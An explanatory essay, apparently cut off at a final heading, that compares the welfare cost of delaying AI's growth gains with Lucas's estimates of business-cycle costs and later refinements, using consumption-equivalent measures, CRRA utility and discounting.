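# The welfare cost of delaying AI, compared with the costs of business cycles and rare disasters

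## The question and the common unit of measurement

The welfare cost of delaying AI is the loss people would bear if the economic gains from advanced artificial intelligence reached them later than they otherwise would. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. They expect it could raise economic growth from 1.75 percent a year to something like 20 to 30 percent if it served human ends, but otherwise they think it could end in human extinction. Slowing or pausing AI development would postpone some of the gains to allow time to reduce the danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the welfare cost of the delay. Economists normally state such costs as the percentage of their consumption (everything households use up, from food to medical care) that people would give up to avoid them.

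Two well-known calculations in this unit gave very different results. Robert Lucas (2003), in the lecture *Macroeconomic Priorities*, estimated that Americans would give up only about 0.05 percent of consumption to eliminate all the ups and downs of the postwar economy. Robert Barro (2007), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, estimated that society would accept up to 20 percent less output every year to eliminate the small chance of an economic collapse.

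Both men assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. In an ordinary business cycle, people stay close to their average standard of living, so a dollar lost in a lean year hurts only slightly more than a dollar gained in a good year helps, and the two nearly cancel. A collapse makes people poor enough that each lost dollar hurts a great deal, so the same assumption implies a larger welfare cost. It is unclear which of these a delay to AI resembles. The missing gains would have gone to people who were already rich and getting richer, which suggests a small welfare cost. But the gains might be enormous, the loss might be permanent, and the delay might itself protect against a disaster.

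### The consumption equivalent

Lucas starts from a person who faces two policies, A and B, and prefers B. Write cA and cB for the person's consumption under each, and U for the utility, or well-being, that a whole stream of consumption provides. The gain from moving from A to B is the number λ that solves

U((1 + λ)cA) = U(cB).

This λ, the consumption equivalent, is the percentage by which someone's consumption under policy A would have to change, at every date and in every state of the world (every way uncertain events could turn out), to make them as well off as under policy B.

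Suppose a person lives for two dates. Policy A provides $40,000 of consumption at each, while policy B provides $40,000 at the first and $50,000 at the second. Suppose also that both dates count equally and that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Well-being then depends on the product of the two amounts, so λ, the proportional increase at both dates that would make A as good as B, has to satisfy (1 + λ)² × 40 × 40 = 40 × 50. This gives λ = 11.8 percent, so a $10,000 raise at the second date alone is worth the same as about $4,700 more at both. That is less than $5,000, half the raise, because all the extra money comes at the date when the person is richer and an extra dollar adds less utility.

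Measuring welfare effects as a percentage of consumption makes very different policies comparable. For example, Lucas estimates that cutting inflation from 10 percent a year to zero would bring a gain of about 1 percent of income in perpetuity, which can be compared directly with his estimate for business cycles.

Spreading the compensation over all dates is a convention, and Lucas says explicitly that there is no single right way to make the comparison. The calculator in *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), published by the grantmaking organisation Coefficient Giving, converts the gain from faster growth into an amount of cash paid out today. The loss from delaying AI can likewise be expressed with a whole-path measure, as a percentage of consumption at all dates, or with a present-consumption measure, in years of today's consumption at the value a dollar has today. The two measures can give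 very different impressions of the same loss.

### How fast extra consumption loses value

The example assumed that every doubling is worth the same. Economists usually work with a family of assumptions that includes this one, called constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Utility from consuming c in a given year is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. The table shows the results for three values of γ. Each gain is for one year at the higher consumption level, measured in years of today's consumption, with every dollar counted at what one more dollar is worth today.

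| γ | Worth of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Gain from the first doubling | Gain from the second doubling | Most that growth of any size could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

In the two-date example, λ falls from 11.8 percent to 11.1 percent with γ = 2 and to 9.8 percent with γ = 4. These differences are small because the raise is modest, but judging by the last column, they become very large for gains on the scale people expect from AI.

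When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the utility that growth could ever add, and with γ = 4 it provides seven-eighths. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that even a "singularity", in which growth accelerates until consumption is infinite, would give people only a finite amount of utility per year. With γ = 1 or less there is no ceiling, and sufficiently large gains can outweigh almost anything.

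Papers express the ceiling differently. Growiec and Prettner write θ for the curvature parameter and scale utility so that the ceiling is 1/(θ−1), which gives the figures in the table's last column. Jones adds a constant to the formula, and that constant is the ceiling. Without it, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative when γ exceeds 1, so any life would rank below death, whose utility is set at zero. The constant cancels out of any comparison between two consumption paths for people who are alive on both, so it matters only when a policy changes who lives.

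Economists disagree about the right value of γ. Lucas reports that values from 1 to 4 are in common use and favours the low end. Barro needs values from 3 to 4 to account for the gap between the returns on shares and on government bills. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1. The range in use includes some values for which utility has a ceiling and some for which it does not.

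### Risk and time under one parameter

In CRRA utility, γ sets both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Someone with γ = 2 who faces a coin flip between $50,000 and $150,000 of consumption would find a certain $75,000 just as good, even though the flip averages $100,000. Leaving impatience aside, the same person would find $75,000 in both years just as good as $50,000 this year and $150,000 next year. With γ = 4, both figures drop from $75,000 to about $62,000. The formula treats an uncertain outcome and an uneven path over time identically, so anyone who uses it to model a strong dislike of gambles also assumes a strong dislike of having less now and more later.

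But a real person might refuse every bet and still be content to live cheaply now for the sake of a comfortable old age. Lucas describes an alternative, due to the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin among others, that separates the two attitudes. In these Epstein-Zin preferences, γ still governs aversion to risk, but a second parameter, θ, governs timing. Its reciprocal, 1/θ, is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing people are to move consumption from one date to another. Barro uses this form because he needs people who are strongly averse to risk and also fairly relaxed about timing, which CRRA utility doesn't allow.

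The question also arises in work on AI, where the parameter takes on another role. Growiec and Prettner use CRRA utility and warn that it makes an individual's preference for smooth consumption over time determine how much extinction risk humanity should tolerate. They see no obvious reason why the two should be linked. The distinction matters in practice for a delay, because a delay of known length moves consumption between dates without any gamble, while the catastrophe it might prevent is a risk.

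### Discounting

The last input is the discount rate ρ (rho), the yearly rate at which future utility is marked down. At 2 percent, a year of utility fifty years from now counts for about 37 percent of a year of utility today. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2 percent to 5 percent, which over fifty years give weights from about 90 percent down to about 8 percent. If the second date in the earlier example were fifty years away, a 2 percent rate would cut the value of the raise from 11.8 percent of consumption to 6.2 percent.

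When consumption grows steadily, money is discounted faster than utility. An extra dollar is worth less in the future both because future utility counts for less and because the recipient will be richer. Lucas gives the combined rate as r = ρ + γg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 2 and growth at 2 percent, r is 5 percent, and only 1 point of that comes from impatience. If AI pushed growth to 20 percent, r would be 41 percent, with 40 points coming from growth. Lucas also uses the formula to argue for a low γ. Capital in the United States earns around 5 percent after tax and consumption per person grows at around 2 percent, so a γ above 2.5 would require a negative ρ.

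In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers the usual reasons for discounting future utility. The first is that later recipients will be richer, which is a good reason to discount money but not utility, because utility already adjusts for wealth. The second is pure time preference, a bare preference for good things to come sooner. Ord rejects this on moral grounds and adds that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others, such as future generations. He accepts the third reason, the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy the benefit, though he would rather model that chance directly.

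Growiec and Prettner allow their discount rate ρ to reflect short-sightedness, fear of death and fear of human extinction together. A calculation that uses such a rate and also subtracts for deaths or extinction risk may count the same thing twice. If ρ is zero, utility summed over an endless future can be infinite under every policy, so the policies can't be compared. Ord avoids this by considering only futures of finite length.

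### Three kinds of delay

People use "delay" for at least three different things, which Ord distinguishes by drawing humanity's future as a curve over time. A delay shifts the whole curve to the right, a slow-down stretches it so that each later milestone slips further than the one before, and a fixed loss lowers it by the same amount at every date. If the curve is rising, a delay leaves people worse off at each date than they would have been, so it matters for reasons beyond impatience. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* makes this point about the opposite case, moving progress forward.

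How long a delay leaves people worse off depends on how long AI boosts growth. Suppose consumption grows at 2 percent a year without AI and at 10 percent with it, the rate Jones uses for illustration. The next table shows consumption as a multiple of today's level, with and without a five-year delay, for an AI boost that lasts twenty years and for one that never ends.

| Years from now | 20-year boost, no delay | 20-year boost, five years late | Endless boost, no delay | Endless boost, five years late | No AI |
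|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 54.6 | 36.6 | 2.2 |

With the twenty-year boost, the delay is a **recoverable postponement**. Consumption is temporarily as much as a third below the undelayed path, but by year 25 the delayed economy has also had its full twenty years of fast growth, and the two paths are identical from then on. However, the people who lived through the years of lower consumption never get back what they missed, and some of them will have died before the paths meet.

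If the boost is endless, the same five-year delay causes a **permanent level loss**. Growth resumes at the full 10 percent, but consumption stays a third below the undelayed path because the undelayed economy keeps growing at the same rate. Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, describes the same mechanism for a gain. One year of growth at 2.1 percent instead of 2 percent leaves people 0.1 percent richer in all later years, even though growth then returns to 2 percent. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models a much larger effect in a developing country that receives AI's boost to growth ten years late. If the boost is 16 percentage points a year, the country ends up with about a fifth of the income it would have had with prompt adoption, and the gap never closes in his model.

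Gaps of this sort have some historical precedent. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), income per person in Mali was about one-fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today, although the technologies of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world. The comparison shows that such gaps can last, but not how much of this one came from late adoption, which was surely not the only cause. It also concerns one country falling behind another, whereas a worldwide delay would leave no frontier economy to copy from. Whether incomes then caught up to where they would have been without the delay would depend on whether AI-driven growth eventually levelled off.

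**Forfeiture** means never getting the AI transition at all, as in the last column of the table. With the twenty-year boost, people who forfeit it end up with about a fifth of the consumption they could have had. With the endless boost, the gap grows without limit and reaches about 24-fold by year 40. Much of the economics of AI risk is about this case. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, compare a world with transformative AI to one that grows at 1.75 percent a year forever. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separately considers whether to launch superintelligent AI now or never, and how long it would be worth waiting if waiting made the launch safer. The loss from never launching greatly overstates the welfare cost of a five-year pause. It is still relevant to a pause with no end date, because the chance that such a pause becomes permanent is part of its welfare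 cost.

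## Lucas's calculation: why smoothing is worth little and growth a lot

To estimate the welfare cost of business cycles, Lucas imagined a person whose consumption grows along a trend but lands a little above or below it each year, and asked how much consumption that person would give up to stay exactly on the trend. His answer was a small fraction of 1 percent, both in his 1987 book, *Models of Business Cycles*, and in his 2003 lecture, which used newer data. In the book he also asked how much people would give up for faster growth, and the answer was close to a fifth of their consumption.

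### Deriving the cost of fluctuations

Lucas writes consumption in year t as

c_t = A e^(μt) · e^(−σ²/2) · ε_t.

The first part, A e^(μt), is the trend, which starts at A and grows at the rate μ. The last part, ε_t, is the random variation in each year. Its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so if σ is 0.03, consumption stays within about 3 percent of the trend in two years out of three. A rise in the logarithm adds more dollars of consumption than an equal fall removes, so ε_t averages slightly more than 1. The middle part is a small correction that brings average consumption back to the trend. The fluctuating path and the smooth path therefore have the same average in every year, and most of the result depends on this assumption.

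The person has CRRA utility. Let β = 1/(1+ρ) be the weight on utility one year ahead, and let E stand for the average over all the ways luck could turn out. The welfare gain from smoothing is the λ that solves

E Σ β^t [(1+λ)c_t]^(1−γ)/(1−γ) = Σ β^t [A e^(μt)]^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

On the left is the fluctuating path, topped up by λ in every year and every state, and on the right is the smooth one. To solve for λ, take a single year. The average of ε_t raised to any power k is e^(k²σ²/2), a standard property of the log-normal distribution. Setting k = 1−γ and raising the correction to the same power gives

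E[c_t^(1−γ)] = [A e^(μt)]^(1−γ) · e^(−γ(1−γ)σ²/2).

The last factor is the same in every year, so the sums over time on the two sides cancel, and the starting level, the growth rate and the discount rate all disappear with them. What remains is (1+λ)^(1−γ) = e^(γ(1−γ)σ²/2), and therefore 1+λ = e^(γσ²/2). For small values this is

λ ≈ ½γσ².

The welfare cost of business cycles depends only on how much consumption varies around its trend and how risk-averse people are. The rate at which people discount the future doesn't affect it, because the loss from fluctuations is the same share of consumption every year.

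### The result, and what counts as the trend

Between 1947 and 2001, the standard deviation of American consumption per person around a steady growth trend was 0.032. With γ = 1, the formula gives ½ × 0.032² = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent of consumption. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would therefore pay about $20 a year to eliminate every boom and recession. With γ = 4, the highest value Lucas considers, the figure is 0.2 percent, or about $80. In a public lecture at Gresham College, Chadha (2015) estimated around £50 a year for a typical household and compared this to a fraction of the cost of car insurance.

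According to Barlevy (2005), in *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*, Lucas's 1987 calculation used a σ of 0.013 and got 0.008 percent, about a sixth of his later estimate. The later estimate is higher because it measures consumption against a different trend, not because the economy had become more volatile. Cohen (2000), in *A Quantitative Defense of Stabilization Policy*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, still found a σ of 0.013 in data running to 1999 when he drew the trend as Lucas had in 1987, with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter fits a smooth curve that bends with the data, so a slow decade counts as a slower trend. If the trend has a constant growth rate instead, the same decade shows up as years of below-trend consumption. That makes σ about two and a half times as large, and because the formula squares σ, the cost is about six times as large.

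The estimate is tiny either way, but the difference affects what it covers. Lucas measures the welfare cost of departures from a given trend. A policy that changed the trend itself would leave his σ unchanged, so the calculation would omit that policy's cost.

### Why ups and downs nearly cancel

Suppose the person with $40,000 consumes 3.2 percent more than that in one year and 3.2 percent less in another. With log utility, the good year brings a gain worth 3.15 percent of a year's consumption, and the bad year brings a loss worth 3.25 percent. The loss exceeds the gain by 0.10 percent over the two years, or 0.05 percent a year, which is Lucas's answer.

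The same thing holds for any γ. If consumption departs from its average by a small proportion x, the change in utility is worth approximately

x − ½γx²

as a share of that year's consumption. Averaged over good years and bad, the x terms sum to zero, and only the squared term survives. Its average is ½γσ². Economists call the x term first-order and the squared term second-order, and for small movements the second-order term is much smaller: the square of 3 percent is about 0.1 percent.

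A fall in average consumption is not offset by better years. If consumption were 1 percent lower in every year, the welfare loss would be 1 percent, whatever the value of γ. With log utility, fluctuations would need a standard deviation of about 14 percent to do as much harm, more than four times what Americans experienced after World War II. Even with γ = 4, the standard deviation would have to be about 7 percent.

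Second-order losses can still be large when consumption varies a lot. Córdoba and Verdier (2005), in *Lucas vs. Lucas*, applied the same formula to inequality by imagining a child who doesn't yet know which household it will be born into. They put the standard deviation of log consumption across American households at about 0.5, roughly sixteen times Lucas's figure for aggregate consumption over time. The loss grows with the square of the standard deviation, so for the same γ it is about 240 times as large. That comes to about 12 percent of consumption with log utility and far more with higher values of γ. Ordinary recessions have a small welfare cost in Lucas's framework because aggregate consumption barely moves in them.

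### How much policy could remove

Lucas doesn't think governments could or should eliminate all fluctuations. Some may be sensible responses to events. If new technology arrives unevenly, people benefit from producing more when productivity is high, and a policy that forced output to be smooth would make them worse off.

To estimate how much of the variability policy could remove, Lucas draws on studies of its causes. Matthew Shapiro and Mark Watson (1988) separated "demand" shocks, which have no lasting effect on output, from real shocks, such as changes in technology, labour supply and oil prices. Demand shocks accounted for 28 percent of the unpredictable variation in output over the following year, falling to 20 percent at two years and 12 percent at five. Edward Prescott and S. Rao Aiyagari started instead with technology shocks, and estimated that these alone could generate around 80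 percent of the observed variability. Lucas admits that these findings are less consistent than they look, because shocks to taxes or to the terms of trade belong in neither group. He still finds it hard to imagine that better monetary and fiscal policy could remove more than 30 percent of the variability.

The cost is proportional to the variance, so removing 30 percent of the variance would be worth about 0.015 percent of consumption, or $6 a year to the person with $40,000. Later researchers found higher figures by assuming different preferences or looking at the households that recessions hit hardest, but Lucas judged it unrealistic to hope for more than 0.1 percent.

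All of this concerns smoothing beyond what governments already do. Lucas credits the economists who guided postwar policy with part of the period's stability, and Barlevy notes that people might have been much worse off without those efforts. Cohen cites an estimate that consumption was about three times as volatile between the world wars as after World War II. By the formula, that would make the welfare cost of fluctuations about nine times as large.

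Other policies look far more valuable by the same measure. Ending a 10 percent inflation is worth about 1 percent of income, twenty times as much as eliminating every postwar fluctuation. Lucas puts the gain from ending a 200 percent inflation at about 7 percent. He also reviews studies of abolishing the American tax on capital income and raising the money in other ways. In these studies the capital stock eventually grows by 30 to 60 percent and consumption by 7.5 to 15 percent. But people must first consume less while they build up the capital, which reduces the gain to between 2 and 4 percent of consumption. His largest example is France, where Prescott estimated that adopting American tax rates on work and consumption would be worth about 20 percent, although Lucas doubts that a change in the tax structure alone could achieve all of it.

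### What faster growth is worth

Suppose consumption starts from the same level but grows faster by Δg for ever. After t years its logarithm is higher by Δg × t, so with log utility the yearly gain keeps increasing. Adding up these gains with a discount rate of ρ gives Δg/ρ². Raising consumption by λ at every date instead adds log(1+λ) each year, which sums to log(1+λ)/ρ. Setting the two equal,

log(1+λ) = Δg/ρ, or λ ≈ Δg/ρ when the change is small.

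We can read 1/ρ as the average wait for future utility, with each year weighted by its discount factor. At a 5 percent discount rate, the average wait is 20 years, and an extra percentage point of annual growth over 20 years makes people about 20 percent richer.

This is close to what Lucas reported in 1987, when he assumed a β of 0.95 and growth of 3 percent a year. Cohen gives Lucas's result as 17 percent of consumption for one extra point of growth, while Córdoba and Verdier give 20 percent. Both figures are right, but they measure different changes. People whose consumption grew at 4 percent could give up 17 percent of it at every date and be as well off as with 3 percent growth. People whose consumption growth fell from 3 percent to 2 would need 20 percent more consumption at every date to make up for it.

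These values depend heavily on the discount rate, which had no effect on the cost of fluctuations. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the average wait is 50 years, and people would need about 65 percent more consumption to make up for losing one percentage point of growth.

They also assume that faster growth requires no initial cut in consumption. Barlevy (2003), in *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth*, stresses that Lucas's faster path starts from the same level of consumption as the slower one. If people have to invest more for the economy to grow faster, they consume less at first, and the net gain is smaller, as in the capital tax studies.

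Cohen found a further problem. Lucas had considered several values of γ for fluctuations, but his formula for growth holds only when γ = 1. If γ is higher, the future gains go to people who are already much richer and value them less. For a small change, the general result is approximately

λ ≈ Δg/(ρ + (γ−1)g).

With a discount rate of 5 percent, growth of 3 percent and γ = 5, the denominator rises from 5 percent to 17 percent, so the effective average wait falls from 20 years to about 6. Cohen's exact calculation gives about 4.6 percent of consumption for the extra point of growth, roughly a quarter of Lucas's estimate of 17 percent.

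A higher γ therefore raises the cost of fluctuations and lowers the value of growth. The table applies Lucas's formula to his 2003 data and Córdoba and Verdier's formula to an increase in growth from 1.1 to 2.1 percent a year, with β at 0.95.

| γ | Cost of all postwar fluctuations (% of consumption) | Value of one extra point of growth (% of consumption) | Growth value as a multiple of fluctuation cost |
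|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21 | about 400 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 15 | about 150 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 10 | about 50 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 4.8 | about 9 |

Growth is worth more than smoothing at every value of γ that Lucas considers, but how much more depends on γ. Cohen describes the 1987 result as showing that an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth is worth nearly 50 times as much as perfect smoothing. That ratio compares the value of growth at γ = 1 with the cost of fluctuations at γ = 5. Using γ = 1 for both would give a ratio above 200, while Cohen gets about 10 using γ = 5 for both.

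### Stabilization that raises the average

Lucas's smoothing removes the good years along with the bad. Cohen estimates the value of eliminating only the bad ones. With γ = 5 and the 1987 value of σ, he finds that people would give up about 1 percent of consumption for this, 25 times the roughly 0.04 percent they would give up for Lucas's version. Almost all of the difference arises because removing the bad years raises average consumption by about 1 percent.

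Cohen's figure is somewhat generous. He draws every year from the upper half of the distribution, so a bad year becomes a typical good year. A policy that only lifted bad years to the trend would raise the average by about half as much, which would still be worth about a dozen times Lucas's figure.

Cohen himself raises a different difficulty. Filling in every trough raises average consumption, so some years then fall below the new average, and a government could go on filling in troughs until every year was a peak year. To avoid this, he uses Milton Friedman's "plucking" model, in which an economy runs along a ceiling set by its capacity and recessions pull it down, like a string plucked away from a board. The model has no booms above capacity to offset the recessions, and preventing all the recessions is again worth about 1 percent.

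Whether Lucas or Cohen is right about recessions depends on whether stabilization policy can raise average output, and Cohen leaves open whether governments could do this at low cost. But the comparison shows why Lucas's number is so small. Both calculations use the same utility function and start with the same volatility, yet the welfare effect is 25 times larger when the policy raises average output.

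### A delay lowers the average

Delaying AI would also change average consumption. In the earlier example of a twenty-year boost that arrives five years late, from the start of the delay until year 25 people consume less than they would have without it. They never consume more, so the loss is first-order. Lucas's result for fluctuations would apply only to a policy that made consumption more volatile without changing its average, and only if the fluctuations were small.

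The curvature of utility can still make the welfare loss from a delay small, but here the reason is that the people who miss out will already be richer than people today. If they are twice as rich, losing 1 percent of their consumption means losing twice as many dollars, but with γ = 2 each dollar is worth a quarter as much to them, so the loss is half as bad. If they are eight times as rich, it is an eighth as bad. With γ = 1 the two effects cancel, and losing 1 percent is equally bad at any level of wealth.

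A delay therefore falls under Lucas's growth calculation, in which a higher γ makes the loss smaller. His figure of 17 to 20 percent for a percentage point of growth is not an estimate of the welfare cost of a delay, because it assumes a permanent change in growth, while a delay of fixed length changes growth only temporarily.

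## What makes the cost of fluctuations larger

Lucas arrived at his estimate of 0.05 percent by assuming that a bad year has no effect on the next one, that everyone shares the loss equally, and that average consumption would be the same without business cycles. Economists who dropped one of these assumptions usually found a higher cost, because downturns then have lasting effects, hurt some people more than others, or reduce average consumption. Others kept Lucas's framework but inferred from share prices that people dislike risk far more than he assumed.

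### Shocks that never fade

Suppose a recession lowers consumption by 1 percent. In Lucas's calculation, consumption the following year is as likely to be above its trend as below it. If the loss never fades, the following year starts 1 percent lower, and any new shock comes on top of that. Reis (2005), in *The Time-Series Properties of Aggregate Consumption*, allows for these two cases and everything in between. He assumes that a fraction η of this year's gap between consumption and its trend carries over to next year. The welfare cost is then approximately

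λ ≈ ½γσ² / (r − g + 1 − η²),

where σ is now the standard deviation of each year's new shock, r is the return on savings and g is the growth rate of consumption. Reis considers values of r − g from 1 to 3 percent. At 2 percent, if nothing carries over (η = 0), the denominator is close to 1 and the result is almost the same as Lucas's. With η = 0.9 the cost is about five times as large, and with η = 1 it is 51 times as large.

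The cost rises so steeply because small permanent shocks accumulate. A typical yearly shock to American consumption is about 1.1 percent, but if shocks never fade, the standard deviation of consumption fifty years ahead is nearly 8 percent.

Making shocks permanent raises Lucas's estimate by less than a factor of 51. He treated the whole gap between consumption and its trend, typically 2.8 percent in Reis's data, as a single year's shock, although much of it had built up over several years. With the smaller yearly shock, permanence raises the cost from 0.04 percent of consumption to about 0.3 percent when γ = 1. Reis's overall range is 0.5 to 5 percent because he also uses higher values of γ and models in which one year of fast growth makes another more likely.

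Maurice Obstfeld had already estimated the cost of fluctuations with permanent shocks in 1994, and found it was at most 1.8 percent. Reis argues that Obstfeld's results were low because his assumptions implied a return on capital of between 9 and 49 percent a year, and at such high rates losses decades away hardly count. The actual return after tax is around 4 or 5 percent.

Reis's tests on data from 1947 to 2003 favour permanent shocks over a return to a fixed trend. But Barlevy points out that a permanent shock is a change in the trend, which probably reflects what the economy can produce, and central banks can do little about that. Reis accepts that his figures combine business cycles with uncertainty about long-run growth. A delay to AI resembles a permanent shock if it causes a permanent level loss, but not if the loss is later recovered.

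### Losses that fall on few people

Total consumption can fall by 3 percent because everyone consumes 3 percent less, or because one household in ten consumes 30 percent less and the others' consumption doesn't change. With log utility, the welfare loss, valued at pre-recession marginal utility, is equivalent to 3.05 percent of a year's consumption in the first case and 3.6 percent in the second. With γ = 4, the figures are 3.2 and 6.4 percent. Aggregate data are the same in both cases, so a calculation like Lucas's gives the same result for both.

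Concentrated losses raise the cost of business cycles only if smoothing the economy would reduce the risks individuals face, and it might not. In one of Barlevy's examples, workers have a 3 percent chance of being unemployed in a boom and a 9 percent chance in a recession, and booms and recessions are equally common. A policy that held unemployment at 6 percent would leave each worker with the same overall chance of being out of work. Andrew Atkeson and Christopher Phelan reasoned this way and put the gain from stabilization at 0.02 percent of consumption, nearly all of it from steadier interest rates.

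*On the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell and Smith, 1999) assumes that stabilization does reduce individual risk. In its model, people can lose their jobs and cannot insure against it, and some families are too impatient to save. This produces a realistic distribution of wealth, with the richest 5 percent of households owning 54 percent of it, compared with 51 percent in the United States. Lucas reports from a later version of the work that eliminating cycles is worth about 0.1 percent of consumption on average, but about 4 percent to unemployed people with little wealth. The very rich gain up to 2 percent, probably because other people save less for emergencies, which raises interest rates. Many households in the middle lose slightly.

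Barlevy gives the average from the same work as −0.66 percent, which would mean that business cycles do a little good overall. Lucas also mentions a negative result, but it comes from comparing an economy with cycles to one without, after each has had time to settle. People in the economy with cycles have saved more as a precaution and therefore own more capital, and the comparison doesn't fully count what they gave up to build it. The figure of 0.1 percent includes the transition from one economy to the other. *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues, 2009) found average gains more than ten times Lucas's.

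Kjetil Storesletten, Chris Telmer and Amir Yaron, in *The Welfare Cost of Business Cycles Revisited* (2000), found that households' earnings become much more unequal in recessions, and that people whose earnings fall tend to stay behind for years. A recession that is mild for the country is therefore a large and lasting loss for a small number of people. They estimate that eliminating cycles is worth 0.6 percent of consumption on average with γ = 2 and 2.5 percent with γ = 4. Doubling γ roughly quadruples the cost here, but only doubles it in Lucas's formula. For households without savings, the gains are 1.5 and 7.4 percent for the same values of γ.

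Lucas replied that the people without savings in this model are mostly young, and that in reality their families can often help them. After allowing for this and assuming log utility, he found gains no larger than Krusell and Smith's. He added that even the higher estimates would raise his figure only about fivefold. This is a fair point about the average gain, but the average is a poor guide to how much an unemployed person without savings would gain. The harm from delaying AI could also be concentrated, for example if the delay held back a treatment that some patients needed urgently.

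### Volatility that slows growth

Fluctuations would be much more costly if they slowed economic growth. They might do so because uncertainty discourages firms from investing. But extra investment means less consumption at first, and the studies in Barlevy's survey put the welfare cost of this effect at no more than 0.5 percent.

Barlevy argues in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* that steadier investment would raise growth even if average investment stayed the same. A firm that doubles its research budget one year and cuts it to nothing the next will probably learn less than one that spends the same total evenly, because it can't run twice as many projects well at once. If the whole economy works like this, a boom in investment adds less to growth than an equally large slump takes away. Barlevy estimates that holding investment at its average level would raise growth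 in consumption per person from 2 percent a year to about 2.35 percent, without an initial cut in consumption. He values this at 7.5 to 8 percent of consumption. Most of that follows from Lucas's growth formula, in which an extra 0.35 percentage points of growth is worth about 7 percent of consumption at a 5 percent discount rate.

Lucas called this line of research promising, but objected that the result depends on a single parameter, which sets how quickly the returns to investment diminish within a year. There is little evidence on its value. Other economists have argued that volatility helps growth. Andrei Shleifer suggested that firms develop new technologies to earn the high profits of a boom. Boyan Jovanovic suggested that growth requires experiments, some of which fail badly. Barlevy answers that stabilization would also raise average profits, and that a government could soften the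 effects of failed experiments without preventing the experiments themselves. The estimate of 7 to 8 percent is therefore possible but weakly supported. Delaying AI would have a comparable cost only if it permanently slowed growth.

### Risk aversion inferred from share prices

Shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds. If this gap is entirely a reward for risk, investors must be extremely risk-averse, with γ around 50 or 100 under CRRA utility. Thomas Tallarini accepted a value of about 100, using Epstein-Zin preferences to separate risk aversion from attitudes to timing. He assumed fluctuations no larger than those in Lucas's calculation, but people roughly a hundred times as averse to them, and estimated the cost of fluctuations at 10 percent of consumption.

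People are unlikely to be this cautious. Someone with γ = 100 who faced a coin flip between $50,000 and $150,000 of consumption would accept about $50,350 for certain instead. Lucas notes that nobody has found such extreme caution in people's choices of insurance or investments, in the extra pay for risky jobs, or in state lottery revenue. He concludes that the high return on shares probably has some other explanation.

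Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann used asset prices instead of choosing a utility function. Some assets pay out mainly when the economy is doing well, and others when it is doing badly. By comparing their prices, Alvarez and Jermann estimated how much investors would pay to reduce a particular kind of risk in consumption. Removing all variability around the long-run trend was worth about 30 percent of consumption, while removing only cycles of eight years or less was worth about 0.3 percent.

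On this evidence, investors worry mostly about a long period of slow growth. American consumption per person grew by about 3 percent a year in the 1960s and about 2 percent in the rest of the postwar period, and Barlevy explains that shares tended to do badly when trend growth was weak. Lucas takes 0.3 percent as the relevant figure for stabilization policy and reduces it to 0.1 percent, because he thinks policy could remove less than a third of the variability. This is his strongest reply to the larger estimates, since he accepts the high aversion to risk and still gets a small number. But high aversion to risk also means that uncertainty about long-run growth may have a very large welfare cost. It would raise the welfare cost of an AI delay only if the delay made long-run growth less certain.

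### Recessions as shortfalls

Well before Cohen's calculation, Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that good policy would raise average consumption by filling in the troughs of the business cycle without shaving off the peaks. Barlevy applied their method to consumption and found that consumption averages 1.6 to 1.9 percent below the line through its peaks, so people would gain about that much if policy kept the economy on that line. The method assumes that the economy could have sustained every peak, so the estimate is too high if some booms were unsustainable.

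Several economists have tried to explain why the losses in bad years should exceed the gains in good years. Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey suggested that firms must choose their equipment before they know how much they will sell, and that in a volatile economy they more often end up with the wrong kind. They estimated that this lowers output by 1.7 percent on average.

*Markups, Gaps, and the Welfare Costs of Business Fluctuations*, by Galí, Gertler and López-Salido, starts from the fact that taxes and firms' market power keep employment too low even in normal times. An extra hour of work would produce more than the worker's lost free time is worth. This gap widens in a recession, so each further hour of lost work does more harm than the last. It narrows in a boom, so each extra hour worked does less good. The losses from recessions therefore exceed the gains from booms, but only modestly.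 Barlevy reports an early version of their estimate as 0.3 to 0.75 percent of consumption. Galí and colleagues found much larger losses in the recessions of 1974–75 and 1980–82, which the gains from booms partly offset in the long-run average.

Stéphane Dupraz, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2019) built a full model of Friedman's "plucking" idea and found that eliminating fluctuations was worth about ten times as much as in standard models. An AI delay fits this idea even more closely, because it only ever lowers consumption.

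### How much policy already removes

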